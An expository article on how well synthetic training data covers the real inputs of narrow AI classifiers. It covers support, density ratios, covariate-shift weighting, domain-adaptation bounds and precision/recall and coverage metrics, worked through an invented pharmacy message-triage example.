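# How well synthetic training data covers the real inputs of a narrow AI model

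## Narrow models and the synthetic data they learn from

A narrow model is an AI model built or fine-tuned for one task and a limited range of inputs. Spam filters are narrow models, and so are wake-word detectors, programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, and classifiers that route incoming letters to the right department. A narrow model learns its task from examples that each pair an input, such as a message, sound or image, with the answer the model should give.

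For decades developers mostly collected such examples from the world and had people label them. Many now get them from a generator, a larger model that produces training examples on request. Training examples that come from a model or a simulator, rather than from real events, are called synthetic data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) uses a definition from a report commissioned by the Royal Society, which adds that synthetic data is made to solve a particular data science task. Synthetic data can therefore be judged by how well it serves that task. A set of invented messages for a message-sorting model is good if the model then sorts real messages well, regardless of how convincing the invented ones look.

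*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from the software company Softplan. The company's model reads the court communications that reach a public legal office and decides which unit should handle each one, how urgent it is and whether a court has granted an injunction against the institution. A general-purpose language model could attempt the same job, but the narrow model runs on the office's own machines, so the documents never leave the building. Its developers can also train it on the office's own categories and on Portuguese legal prose. However, the office needs a separate training pipeline for each domain, and a general-purpose model is the better tool for any decision outside that training. Labelled court documents are scarce and partly protected, so most of the training data is synthetic.

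### Starting from nothing or from a general model

A developer can train a narrow model from scratch or fine-tune a general one. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, and everything it learns about language or sound comes from the examples for its one task. To fine-tune, the developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text or images, usually adds a new output layer, and continues training on the task's examples. If a synthetic training set contains no slang, a model trained on it from scratch has had no exposure to slang, while a fine-tuned model has already been trained on plenty of it and may still be able to use what it learned.

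*ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trained both types of model on the same text, 200,000 examples per task generated by GPT-2 XL. It trained an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text word by word) with about 7 million parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with 66 million. On QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the LSTM reached 52% accuracy on human-written test items, barely above chance, and DistilBERT reached 71%. When trained on human-written examples, they scored 69% and 88%. DistilBERT led by about 19 points in both conditions, so the comparison shows that pretraining helps in general but leaves open whether it helps with the particular inputs that a generator omits.

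Activation probes fall between the two types. An activation probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a conversation from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation. The probe is trained from scratch, but its input is a representation that a large general model has already learned. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. These probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the training data for such probes is "almost always synthetic", because labelled conversations are scarce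 for the concepts that people most want to monitor.

### How developers make a synthetic set

Generating synthetic data begins with a description of the task. Checkervarty's basic prompt contains a one-line statement of the task, a paragraph defining the wanted class of conversation, a single contrasting example written by hand, and a request for a varied batch of new conversations. The description can be far longer. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that screens inputs to AI systems for harmful requests, the developers fixed a written "constitution" before they generated any data. It sets out which requests to block and which similar but legitimate ones to allow, such as those related to journalism or victim support. The developers used it to generate, balance, audit and evaluate the data.

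Next the generator produces inputs with labels, and in most pipelines the label comes first. Ye and colleagues pick a label at random, with every label equally likely, and place it in a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:". They then randomly sample a text from the generator's possible continuations of that prompt. Making every label equally likely is convenient, but it already makes the synthetic data differ from real inputs, where one label may be a hundred times more common than another.

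Later pipelines specify more about each text before generating it. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on a few telltale words. So they first had it invent a range of situations, then write messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. Antunes and colleagues go further and sample a full specification for each document (destination unit, legal matter, deadline, sanction and so on). Fixed rules in code turn the specification into labels, and the pipeline then generates a matching text. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, partly ground the generator in real data by putting ten human-written examples from the task's dataset into the prompt.

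Developers then filter the generated data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual stages: removing near-duplicates, checking format, scoring with a judge model, and perplexity filtering, which discards texts to which a reference language model assigns too low a probability. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops any generated patent abstract under 50 words, and any whose word-overlap score reaches 0.90 against another generated abstract or 0.95 against a real one. Such filters can discard much of the output. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that matching the size of a human-made dataset for grammatical tagging and parsing often required generating 3 to 25 times more data, partly because of filtering and partly because the generator's outputs varied too little.

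The developer then trains the narrow model on the remaining data, usually holding some back to choose between versions, and tests the model.

This recipe differs from an older, more modest use of language models, in which the developer has plenty of real texts and uses the model only to label them. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) studies that use separately from generating both the texts and their labels. Some of the model's labels may be wrong, but the messages are still ones that people sent. When the model also writes the messages, it determines which situations appear in the training data, how they are phrased and how often they occur.

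Quality checks usually focus on the labels. In a typical pipeline, a judge model checks each example separately to see whether the label fits the text and whether the text is acceptable. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message and its own confidence from 1 to 10, then removed every message with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. This gives clean labels but removes ambiguous messages, which real users certainly send. The researchers also applied the filter to the mostly human-written test sets, so the reported scores don't cover ambiguous messages either.

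Filtering may well raise fidelity, the realism of each example, but it cannot add inputs that the generator never wrote, so the range of inputs can only stay the same or shrink. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which deals with questions and answers about German law, calls its reviewing model "strictly subtractive". The model cut 31,777 candidate pairs to 23,905 and could not add a new type of question.

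### Why developers generate data

The most obvious reason to train a narrow model on synthetic data is cost. Gan and Li (2025), in *SynTTS-Commands*, used synthetic speech for small voice-command models because recording many speakers is expensive and slow. A new product may also have no users to record. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a prototype whose developers had no large pool of speakers for its wake word, so they used a commercial text-to-speech system and left recordings of real users for later.

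Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to predict the next word. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google avoids reading private chats by having a large model imitate them, with prompts such as "Imagine you are a user messaging family on a mobile phone." Models first trained on this synthetic text had next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than models first trained on ordinary web text. Google still trained the models further on real typing, under privacy protections, and considered that step critical before launch.

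The remaining reason to use synthetic data is that some events are rare. Waymo (2026) has a generative model that simulates the camera and lidar readings of a car that meets a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. Although the company's vehicles have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, it still considers such scenes almost impossible to capture at scale. Engineers can now request these scenes from the model, but they have to think of them first.

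Training on synthetic data is older than language models. In 1987 the Navlab self-driving project used 1,200 synthetic road images in training, and simulators with hand-written rules remained the main source of synthetic data for a long time. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, pair a network that produces images with another that learns to tell those images from real ones. They let developers train a generator on data instead of programming one. With large language models, developers no longer need to train a generator because they can write a prompt instead.

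### The real distribution, the synthetic distribution and the test between them

The real distribution, P, is how often each possible input occurs when the narrow model is in use, and the synthetic distribution, Q, is how often each occurs in the generator's output. Coverage is how much of P has close enough counterparts in the training data. Developers want Q to resemble P, or at least to include whatever is common or important in P, but they often have to build Q without having seen P. Xu and Zhang report that the text people type on phones has characteristics that are hard to capture with public data and developers' own knowledge of the product. A reader who inspects generated examples one by one can judge whether each is realistic, but will not notice what is missing.

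When a developer trains a model on one part of a synthetic set and tests it on another, both parts come from Q. The score therefore measures how well the model has learned the generator's version of the task. If the generator never produces sentence fragments, the test contains none either, so their absence from the training data cannot lower the score.

The synthetic-to-real test avoids this by training a model only on synthetic data and testing it on real data. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) proposed it in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* as "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". On handwritten digits, their classifier scored 97.5% after training on generated digits, against 99.1% after training on real ones. The reverse test, training on real digits and testing on generated ones, gave 98.8%. They considered the reverse test less informative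 because a generator with mode collapse, which keeps repeating a few forms, can pass it if those forms are well drawn.

The synthetic-to-real test needs real inputs with trustworthy labels, and developers usually generate data because they lack these. Many projects therefore skip the test. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents thirteen case studies of medical language systems, and only one reports a score on real messages. That study started from 5,000 real questions about medication and used the generator only to add examples of the rare critical class, so it is not a synthetic-to-real test. The classifier for messages to a medical practice is more typical. A small local model wrote 2,799 usable labeled messages, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT classified urgency with 81% accuracy when tested on messages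 from the same generator.

### A running example: messages to a pharmacy

Later sections return to this invented example. A pharmacy lets customers write in by text message, and a narrow model sorts each message as urgent (a pharmacist should read it at once) or routine (it can wait in the queue). The developer had no real messages before the service opened and trained the classifier entirely on generated ones. Each message counts under one kind only, so a carer's message belongs in the last row even if it is in full sentences.

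| Kind of message | Invented example | Share of real messages (P) | Share of generated messages (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence question | "Can I take ibuprofen with the tablets I collected on Monday?" | 70% | 95% |
| Terse fragment | "took 2 by mistake dizzy" | 20% | 5% |
| Mixed languages | "Se me acabó la insulina, can I come today?" | 8% | 0% |
| Carer writing about someone else | "Mum started the new patches at noon and I can't wake her properly." | 2% | 0% |

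Suppose also that the developer's checks worked perfectly, so that every generated message reads naturally and carries the correct label.

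## What it means for training data to cover real inputs

Each of the pharmacy's generated messages is faultless on its own, but one in ten real messages is of a kind the generator never produced. The generated set lacks coverage, which can be defined precisely using two ideas from probability theory, support and the density ratio.

### Support and density ratio

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. If a real input is outside the support of Q, the generator never produces it, however long it runs. The uncovered share is the probability that a real input falls outside the support of Q, and coverage is the probability that it falls inside. Of the real messages sent to the pharmacy, 8% mix languages and another 2% come from carers. Q contains neither kind, so the uncovered share is 10% and coverage is 90%.

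Support only shows whether a kind of message can occur. The density ratio, P(x)/Q(x), also measures how much its real and generated frequencies differ. The ratio is 70/95, or 0.74, for full sentences, which the generator writes too often, and 20/5, or 4, for terse fragments, which it writes too rarely. It is also how many generated messages the developer needs per real message to get the same number of examples of that kind. A thousand real messages contain about 200 fragments, so the developer needs about 4,000 generated messages to get as many. For the other two kinds, Q(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so no number of generated messages will include, for example, one from a carer.

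A share of exactly zero is an idealisation, because a language model that samples freely gives almost any text some tiny probability. If carers' messages made up one in 100,000 of the generator's outputs, the support would include them, but the density ratio would be 2,000, and a training set of 10,000 messages would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

A graded measure avoids this problem. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "coverage profile" as the probability that the density ratio is at least some threshold N. The paper uses it to work out how many attempts a language model needs to produce a good answer, but the definition works equally well for inputs. In the pharmacy, 30% of real messages have a ratio of at least 2, and 10% have a ratio of at least 100. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the profile in general, because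 it depends on the unknown density of the real data. The pharmacy's developer can't estimate it before the service opens either, because the whole column of real shares is missing.

The calculation also depends on how finely the inputs are divided. Long messages almost never recur word for word, so nearly every real message would count as missing from any training set if coverage required exact copies. Coverage therefore requires only a close enough counterpart. Grouping messages into kinds can overstate coverage, because a kind with many generated examples may still have gaps, for instance if every generated full sentence is polite and correctly spelled. The pharmacy's 10% counts only the kinds with no generated examples, so it is the minimum share of messages left uncovered.

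### Other qualities that a dataset can have without coverage

Fidelity is how believable each example is on its own. A generator that writes only believable sentences such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my antibiotics?" has perfect fidelity but covers none of the fragments. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. The developer could ask for questions about 500 medicines in twenty tones of voice and get a very diverse set in which every customer still writes in English about their own prescription. Correct labels don't improve coverage either, because they apply only to messages already in the set.

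Sample size is the easiest of these to mistake for coverage, because more data usually improves a model. If the pharmacy's developer generates a million messages instead of ten thousand, the set will contain about 950,000 full sentences and 50,000 fragments, but still no message in two languages. The larger set gives a better picture of Q. A few hundred clumsy mixed-language messages, with Spanish that no customer would write, might cover that kind of message well enough for the classifier to learn it, though with lower fidelity.

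Statisticians also use "coverage" for a property of a model's answers. Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), marginal coverage means that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, averaged over the data and the new input. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) contrasts this with conditional coverage, which would have to hold for each input separately. If full sentences and fragments made up 90% of real messages, a pharmacy classifier could reach 90% marginal coverage by including the correct label for all of them and for none of the other messages.

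### What the gap does to the pharmacy's error rate

Suppose the trained classifier mislabels 2% of full sentences, 6% of fragments, and 30% of messages of kinds absent from its training data, and that messages of the same kind are otherwise alike in P and Q. Its overall error rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Those frequencies differ between a synthetic test and real use.

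| Kind of message | Density ratio | Error on this kind | Contribution to synthetic test error | Contribution to real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence question | 0.74 | 2% | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Terse fragment | 4 | 6% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Mixed languages | infinite | 30% | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Carer writing about someone else | infinite | 30% | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Total | | | 2.2% | 5.6% |

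The developer sees an error rate of 2.2%, but customers get 5.6%. Of the 3.4-point difference, 0.4 points come from the wrong mix of sentences and fragments, and 3.0 come from kinds of messages that the training data doesn't cover. Those kinds make up a tenth of the messages but cause more than half of the mistakes.

The 30% is a guess, and no synthetic test could confirm or correct it. Real error would be 2.6% if the classifier got every uncovered message right and 12.6% if it got every one wrong, but the synthetic test would give 2.2% in both cases. Coverage also weights messages by how often they occur, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. Carers' messages can add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate, even if most of them are emergencies.

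### Correcting the frequencies

The part of the gap caused by wrong frequencies has a classical remedy, which assumes covariate shift. Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies in P and Q, but a given input has the same chance of each label in both. For the pharmacy, this means a pharmacist would judge a message the same way whether a customer or a language model wrote it.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies the effect of weighting training examples, with the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) as the central choice of weight. With this weight, a fragment counts four times and a full sentence 0.74 times. An input appears among the generated examples with frequency Q(x), so multiplying by the ratio gives its real frequency, P(x). Test results can be weighted in the same way. In the pharmacy, the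 weighted synthetic error is 0.74 × 1.9 plus 4 × 0.3, or 2.6 points, which is what the covered kinds of input contribute to real error. Weighting can't reveal the 3.0 points from the uncovered kinds, because there are no examples of them to weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the general condition that every input possible in use must also be possible in training.

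Even where that condition holds, weighting doesn't always improve the model. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and labels. Such a model will make errors somewhere, and the weights shift them towards inputs that are rare in reality. If the model can express the true relationship, unweighted training is best. A large neural network is probably closer to this case than the polynomial regressions in Shimodaira's examples are.

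Large ratios also make the result depend heavily on a few examples. Among 1,000 generated pharmacy messages, 50 fragments would carry 22% of the total weight, so a handful of odd ones could noticeably shift the result. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction*, guarantees for finite samples require the square of the density ratio to have a finite average, and in practice it often doesn't. Weighting is still common, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a usual compromise, raising the ratio to a power. With a power of one half, a fragment counts twice instead of four times. This makes the correction incomplete but reduces the influence of those few examples.

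### Bounding real error by the distance between distributions

Work on domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one source of data performs on another, seeks an upper bound on the real error. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) begins with a simple bound. Real error is at most the synthetic error, plus a distance d₁ between the distributions P and Q, plus any difference in how the synthetic and real data label the same inputs. The distance d₁ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. In the pharmacy, the largest gap is for full sentences, at 70% against 95%, so d₁ is 50 points and the bound allows a real error of 52.2%. This is correct but not very useful, since the true worst case is 12.6%. The bound is loose because it ignores which messages the classifier gets wrong.

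d₁ gives a loose bound and cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a divergence that measures differences only in regions where two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree. A developer can approximate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones, which requires real inputs but no task labels for them. The more accurately the classifier separates the two, the larger the divergence.

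The improved bound also includes a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the two distributions. If λ is large, no such classifier does well on both, so training on the source data alone can't be expected to produce one that does well on real inputs. Computing λ requires labelled real inputs, so a developer with only generated data must assume it is small.

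*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that every one of these terms is needed, whatever the learning algorithm. Its basic example places points at small equal steps along a line from 0 to 1. The training data consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the real data consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so the divergence for threshold classifiers is tiny. Yet a threshold that classifies every odd point correctly is wrong about almost every even point.

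The general proof does not specify the labels of the even points. Labelling them all 1 and labelling them all 0 both fit the learner's data, even if that data includes the even points without labels. Whichever classifier the learner picks, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. A small divergence and a small λ together guarantee success, and the covariate shift assumption can't replace either one.

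*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also shows that weighting can increase the error on real inputs. It describes two tasks that look the same to a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled real inputs. Weighting lowers the real error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The harmful case depends on real inputs having different labels from identical training inputs, which unlabelled data cannot reveal.

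### Full, partial and no overlap

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, apply this theory to generated data. They consider a classifier with two labels and assume covariate shift. Even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong about ambiguous inputs, so they measure excess error, the error beyond that classifier's. What they can prove depends on whether the generator's support contains all, part or none of the real distribution.

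With full overlap, a model learns from synthetic data at a predictable rate. Odunlami and colleagues prove that when training and test data come from the same distribution, excess error is at most proportional to the square root of ε + r. The term ε is the mismatch that remains even for the best model of the chosen type, and r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. If ε is negligible, the bound falls with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

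The same rate holds on real inputs if the density ratio never exceeds some maximum M. The proof compares the model's predicted label probabilities with the true ones. The average mismatch on real inputs equals the average on synthetic inputs weighted by the density ratio, so it is at most M times the unweighted synthetic average. Excess error is at most proportional to the square root of this mismatch, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of √M. If the pharmacy received only full sentences and fragments, in their present proportion, M would be 4.4 and the guarantee would be about 2.1 times weaker than with real data.

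If the ratio has no maximum but its large values are rare enough, the bound still shrinks as data is added, but more slowly. When only the average of the ratio's square is finite, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. Either condition is hard to check for an actual generator. Generative adversarial networks build each image from a fairly short list of numbers, so their outputs most likely occupy a thinner region than real images do. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, may give every possible image some probability, and whether they meet either condition is an open question.

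The pharmacy's synthetic data only partly overlaps its real inputs, so the guarantee no longer holds. Odunlami and colleagues construct a classifier that follows the best possible rule wherever the generator produces data and the opposite of that rule everywhere else. Reversing the answers on the uncovered region doesn't increase the error on synthetic data, because no synthetic data falls there. If the model type is flexible enough to come close to this combined rule, some setting of its parameters is nearly perfect under Q and nearly as wrong as possible on the uncovered part of P. Such a classifier at the pharmacy would sort all sentences and fragments correctly but put the woman whose mother won't wake up in the routine queue. Its error on real inputs is the 12.6% calculated earlier, or 10% if it makes no mistakes on the covered kinds.

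Even infinitely many synthetic examples would not expose such a classifier, because any score computed from synthetic data is the same for it as for the ideal one. Validation, early stopping and model comparison on synthetic data therefore can't tell the two apart. The worst case is worse for more flexible model types, which can follow the reversed rule more closely. The theorem shows that such a classifier can exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

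If the synthetic and real inputs don't overlap at all, the same construction applies to every real input. When a perfect rule exists, a classifier can then have almost no error on synthetic inputs and almost 100% error on real ones.

### Why small distances don't help, and what does

Synthetic inputs can be very close to real ones without covering them. One common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move each synthetic input to turn Q into P. This distance is small for the odd and even points on the line, because moving each odd point by one small step turns one distribution into the other. But the two distributions have no point in common, and a flexible classifier can answer one way on the odd points and the other way on the even ones. Similarly, if each generated photograph differed from a real one by a faint pattern in the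 pixels, the Wasserstein distance could be tiny even though the two distributions had no overlap.

The construction depends on a classifier that can reverse its answer within a very short distance. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by ruling this out. They assume a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the classifier's score, which is positive for one label and negative for the other, changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. They assume the same of the true log-odds of the label.

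Each synthetic input that the classifier gets right is then the center of a ball in which the classifier agrees with the best possible rule. Suppose the classifier's score at such an input is 3 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The score cannot reach zero within 6 units, so the classifier's answer stays the same that far out. If the true log-odds at the same input are 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit, the correct answer stays the same for 2 units. The ball's radius is the smaller distance, 2 units. The classifier's excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all such balls. This bound can be useful even when P and Q have no overlap. A real input is "close enough" to the synthetic data, and counts as covered, if it lies in at least one of these balls.

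The Wasserstein distance becomes informative again under a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the score and the label probabilities can change. A further bound takes the ε and r of the full-overlap case and adds the distance multiplied by a constant that sets this limit. But limiting how fast a classifier can change also limits what it can learn, so ε grows as the constant shrinks.

The assumption about the true labels is hard to satisfy for text. "Took 2 paracetamol" is routine and "took 20 paracetamol" is an emergency, though the messages differ by only one character. Under any distance measure that puts them close together, the protected balls are tiny. A developer also can't calculate the size of the balls, because it depends on the true log-odds, which the model is supposed to learn.

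### Experiments with moving disks and generated animals

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. To test full overlap, they trained small networks on points drawn from a disk and tested them on a ring inside it, using 100 random seeds. Training on the disk worked almost as quickly as training on the ring. With few examples, the results varied far more from run to run, because a small sample from the disk may include hardly any points in the ring. They conclude that developers should plan to use many more synthetic examples than they would need real ones. This is sensible advice when there is full overlap, but extra examples don't help in a region that the generator leaves out.

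They then started with identical real and synthetic disks and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When it moved across the line between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error jumped almost immediately to chance. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were already at chance. When the disk moved along the dividing line instead, both classes stayed in the training data, and the median error remained well below chance even after the disks stopped overlapping. The uncovered share reached 100% in both cases, so a model's success outside its training data depends heavily on whether the rule it learned still holds there. Results varied widely between runs on both paths, and good results on synthetic data did not indicate which runs would fail.

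The larger experiment used 10,400 photographs from ImageNet, 1,300 from each of four big cat and four bear categories. A vision-language model described each photograph, and image generators made new pictures from the descriptions. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 images, and HunyuanImage 3.0, which needs more computation, made 1,000, for a total of 32,200. This is a favourable test for synthetic data because every picture began as a description of a real photograph, so the contents match far more closely than when a developer invents situations from nothing.

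A classifier built on V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data does not include ImageNet, could still tell real from generated images with near-perfect accuracy. Two distributions can be perfectly separated exactly when they have zero overlap, so the result suggests that the supports are mostly separate. This undermines the premise of full overlap, on which the favourable theorem depends. The generated set may still include every kind of bear, because the classifier may be picking up on fine texture or other traces of the generator that are unrelated to which animal is in the picture.

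The researchers next deliberately trained networks to classify synthetic images correctly and real images wrongly, using correct labels for the synthetic images and inverted labels for the real ones. The networks had error of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. If real and generated images overlapped fully, the correct and inverted labels would contradict each other as the synthetic set grew, and no network could fit both. The result therefore supports the other evidence that real and synthetic images are separate. However, the experiment needed deliberately mislabeled real images, which no ordinary project would use, and the researchers say that such models would almost certainly never arise in normal training.

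Results were much better for normally trained networks. The researchers trained 90 architectures from 14 families on synthetic images alone and compared their errors on synthetic and real test images. The two were strongly correlated for each generator. Qwen-Image had the highest r², 0.92, which means that differences in synthetic error account for 92% of the variation in real error between architectures. A developer could reasonably use a synthetic test to choose among such networks, but not to estimate their real error rates, because the correlation would be just as high if every network made five times as many mistakes on real images.

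The pattern fits earlier findings on real data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets. They found strong correlations between the two on photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, but weaker ones in other cases, including a set of tissue images and some artificially corrupted photographs. The relationship is common enough to be useful, but a developer can't assume it holds on a new task.

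### Why training rarely finds the worst case

The synthetic data is consistent with both a classifier that is wrong 99.25% of the time and 90 ordinary ones that behave sensibly, so the difference must come from how networks learn. Odunlami and colleagues leave the explanation open, but they connect it to the older puzzle of why large networks work on new data. These networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works.

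In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to classify photographs of house numbers. They trained one normally and the other with an added penalty for correct answers on further images from the same source. Both classified the training set perfectly, but on test images the normal network scored 97.1% and the penalized one 28.2%.

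In their explanation, each solution is surrounded by a region of parameter settings that fit the training data almost as well, and the regions around bad solutions are narrower. The space of settings has one dimension per parameter, and in many dimensions a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. A region 10% narrower in each of 1,000 directions has about 10⁻⁴⁶ times the volume, and real networks have far more than 1,000 parameters. Any search that is even partly random will therefore almost always end up in the larger region.

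The pharmacy classifier that gets every mixed Spanish and English message wrong is plausibly one of these narrow solutions. It would have to detect that a message mixes the two languages and then reverse its usual answer, and nothing in training rewards this. Applying what the model has learned about words like "dizzy" and "insulin" to every message is simpler. That may work well or badly on unfamiliar messages, but it is unlikely to give the wrong answer every time.

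In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirm the volume result on two more image datasets and then show its limits. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set produced noticeably smaller regions. But when they trained on a small part of the data, the largest regions belonged to solutions that generalised poorly. The much better solutions found with the full dataset also fitted the small one, but occupied so little volume that training on the small dataset never reached them. More data helped by shrinking the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones.

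For synthetic data, this suggests that volume protects a model from systematic inversion but doesn't lead it to the right answer on inputs it has never seen. A rule that handles carers' messages correctly may lie in one of the small regions that training would find only if the data included carers' messages. This inference is tentative because both sets of experiments tested networks on new examples of familiar kinds. The protection also depends on where training starts. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that ordinary training from random starting points appears to avoid bad solutions, but that the same procedure can end in one when it begins from a starting point constructed using only unlabelled training data.

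## Measuring the gap between generated and real inputs

The guarantees for synthetic training data depend on how much it overlaps with real inputs. A developer can estimate that overlap from an unlabeled sample of real inputs. The pharmacy could save its first 500 customer messages and compare them with the generated set before a pharmacist sorts any of them.

Most methods start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for an input, and similar inputs should get similar numbers. The methods treat each list as a point in space and differ in how they compare the real points with the generated ones.

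### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues introduced precision and recall for generative models in 2018. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler form. In this form, precision is the probability that a generated input falls within the support of P, and recall is the probability that a real input falls within the support of Q. Recall is therefore the same as coverage. The pharmacy's generated set has 100% precision and 90% recall.

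Sajjadi and colleagues used relative densities instead of supports. Their method divides the points into clusters and produces a curve of precision and recall values, with the simpler support-based definitions at its two ends. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that it estimates those ends poorly. If a generator produces many similar outputs in a small region, a cluster there may contain no real inputs, and the method gives low precision even though every output is realistic.

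Their own method estimates each support directly. It draws a ball around each real point, with a radius equal to the distance to that point's k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, these balls estimate the support of P. Balls drawn the same way around the generated points estimate the support of Q. Precision is the share of generated points inside at least one real ball, and recall is the share of real points inside at least one generated ball. The researchers used k = 3 and 50,000 points from each distribution. When they restricted a face generator to less and less varied faces, recall fell to zero while precision stayed high, as expected.

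This method's weakness is that it gives an isolated point a very large ball. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, a "generated" set of just the two training images farthest from each other. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so their balls are large enough to contain the entire training set. The generated set therefore gets perfect precision and almost certainly perfect recall, even though it contains only two copied images.

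### Density and coverage, with a small example

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues avoid most of this problem by drawing balls only around real points, which include fewer outliers. Their coverage score is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated point. They propose replacing precision with density, which is the average number of balls that contain each generated point, divided by k.

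Suppose k is 1 and the embedding is a single number, so pharmacy messages lie along a line. Five real messages lie at 11, 13, 20, 22 and 25. The first two are fragments and the others are full sentences. Four generated messages, all full sentences, lie at 19, 21, 23 and 26. The real message at 25 is 3 away from its nearest real neighbour, and the other four are each 2 away from theirs. The balls around the real messages therefore run from 9 to 13, 11 to 15, 18 to 22, 20 to 24 and 22 to 28.

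Only the last three of the five balls contain generated messages, so the coverage score is 3/5, or 60%. The four generated messages lie in one, two, two and one balls, respectively. These counts add up to six, and dividing by four gives a density of 1.5.

Now the generator adds a garbled message at 4. Its nearest generated neighbour is 15 away, so its ball extends to 19 and contains both fragments.

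| Measure | Four generated messages | With the garbled message added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| Density | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Coverage score | 60% | 60% |

Recall rises to 100% because of a message that resembles no fragment at all, while the coverage score stays where it was.

The example above shows the arithmetic, but five real points are too few to judge a generator. If a generator is perfect, meaning its points come from the same distribution as the real ones, its expected coverage score depends only on k and the sample sizes. Naeem and colleagues derive an exact formula for this score. With k = 1, five real points and four generated ones, a perfect generator averages only 50%, so the 60% above is no evidence of a gap. For large, equal samples, the expected score is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. They recommend k = 5 and 10,000 points of each type, which gives a perfect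 generator an expected score of 96.9%.

The same reasoning applies to kinds of input that the generator produces too rarely. The ball around a real point is empty when all of the point's k nearest neighbours are real. If the real and generated samples are the same size, and real points are w times as dense as generated ones in that region, this happens with probability (w/(1 + w))ᵏ. For the pharmacy's fragments, w is 4, so with k = 5 about a third of their balls are empty. The whole generated set would score about 82%, although its true coverage is 90%. With four times as many generated messages, the score would rise to 89%, so a developer comparing two generators should use the same number of outputs from each.

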